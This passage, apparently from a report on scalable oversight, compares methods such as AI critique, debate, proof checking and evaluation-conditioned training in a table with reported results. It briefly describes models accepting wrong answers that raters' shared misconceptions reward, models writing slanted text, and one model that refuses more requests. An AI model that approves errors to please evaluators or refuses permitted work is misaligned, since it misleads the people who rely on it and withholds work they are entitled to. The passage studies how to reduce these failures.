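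The method worked in six of the nine runs behind that average and failed in the other three. The test was also fairly easy. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model had seen evaluators who favoured honesty. Raters who share a misconception about warfarin would give the model no such examples on that subject.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. Labelling reduced the harm from the slanted articles, but leaving them out worked better still. The original model, which had not been trained on them, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, although it refused more requests.

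The table compares where each method gets its standard and what it still needs from people.

| Method | Source of the standard | Remaining dependence on raters | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critique | A judge's verdict after reading objections | They must be able to check the objections | Fewer wrong answers approved in three of five pairs of models (Elasky and colleagues) |
| Debate | A judge's verdict after hearing both sides | Their shared errors can still decide the winner | 45% of the gap to training on correct answers recovered (Kenton and colleagues); people's accuracy up from 41.3% to 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) |
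| Tests and experiments | What happens when someone runs the program or the trial | None for the verdict, but people choose the test and interpret trials | 77.3% accuracy with an answer checker, 72.6% with an AI judge (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Proof checking | The rules of logic | Experts must confirm that the formal statement is the intended one | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Lean and Mathlib communities) |
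| Easy-to-hard generalization | Correct labels on easy questions | They label the easy questions and can't confirm the hard ones | 87% success at ranking safe commands above malicious ones (Canavan and colleagues) |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Whatever idea makes the model's own labels fit together best | They describe the task and check how the model interpreted it | 90.9% on TruthfulQA, 92.0% with correct labels (Wen and colleagues) |
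| Evaluation-conditioned training | The model's idea of a better evaluator | They supply the ratings, and someone must describe their flaws accurately | Wrong answers accepted 21.6% of the time, down from 47.9% (Harris and colleagues) |
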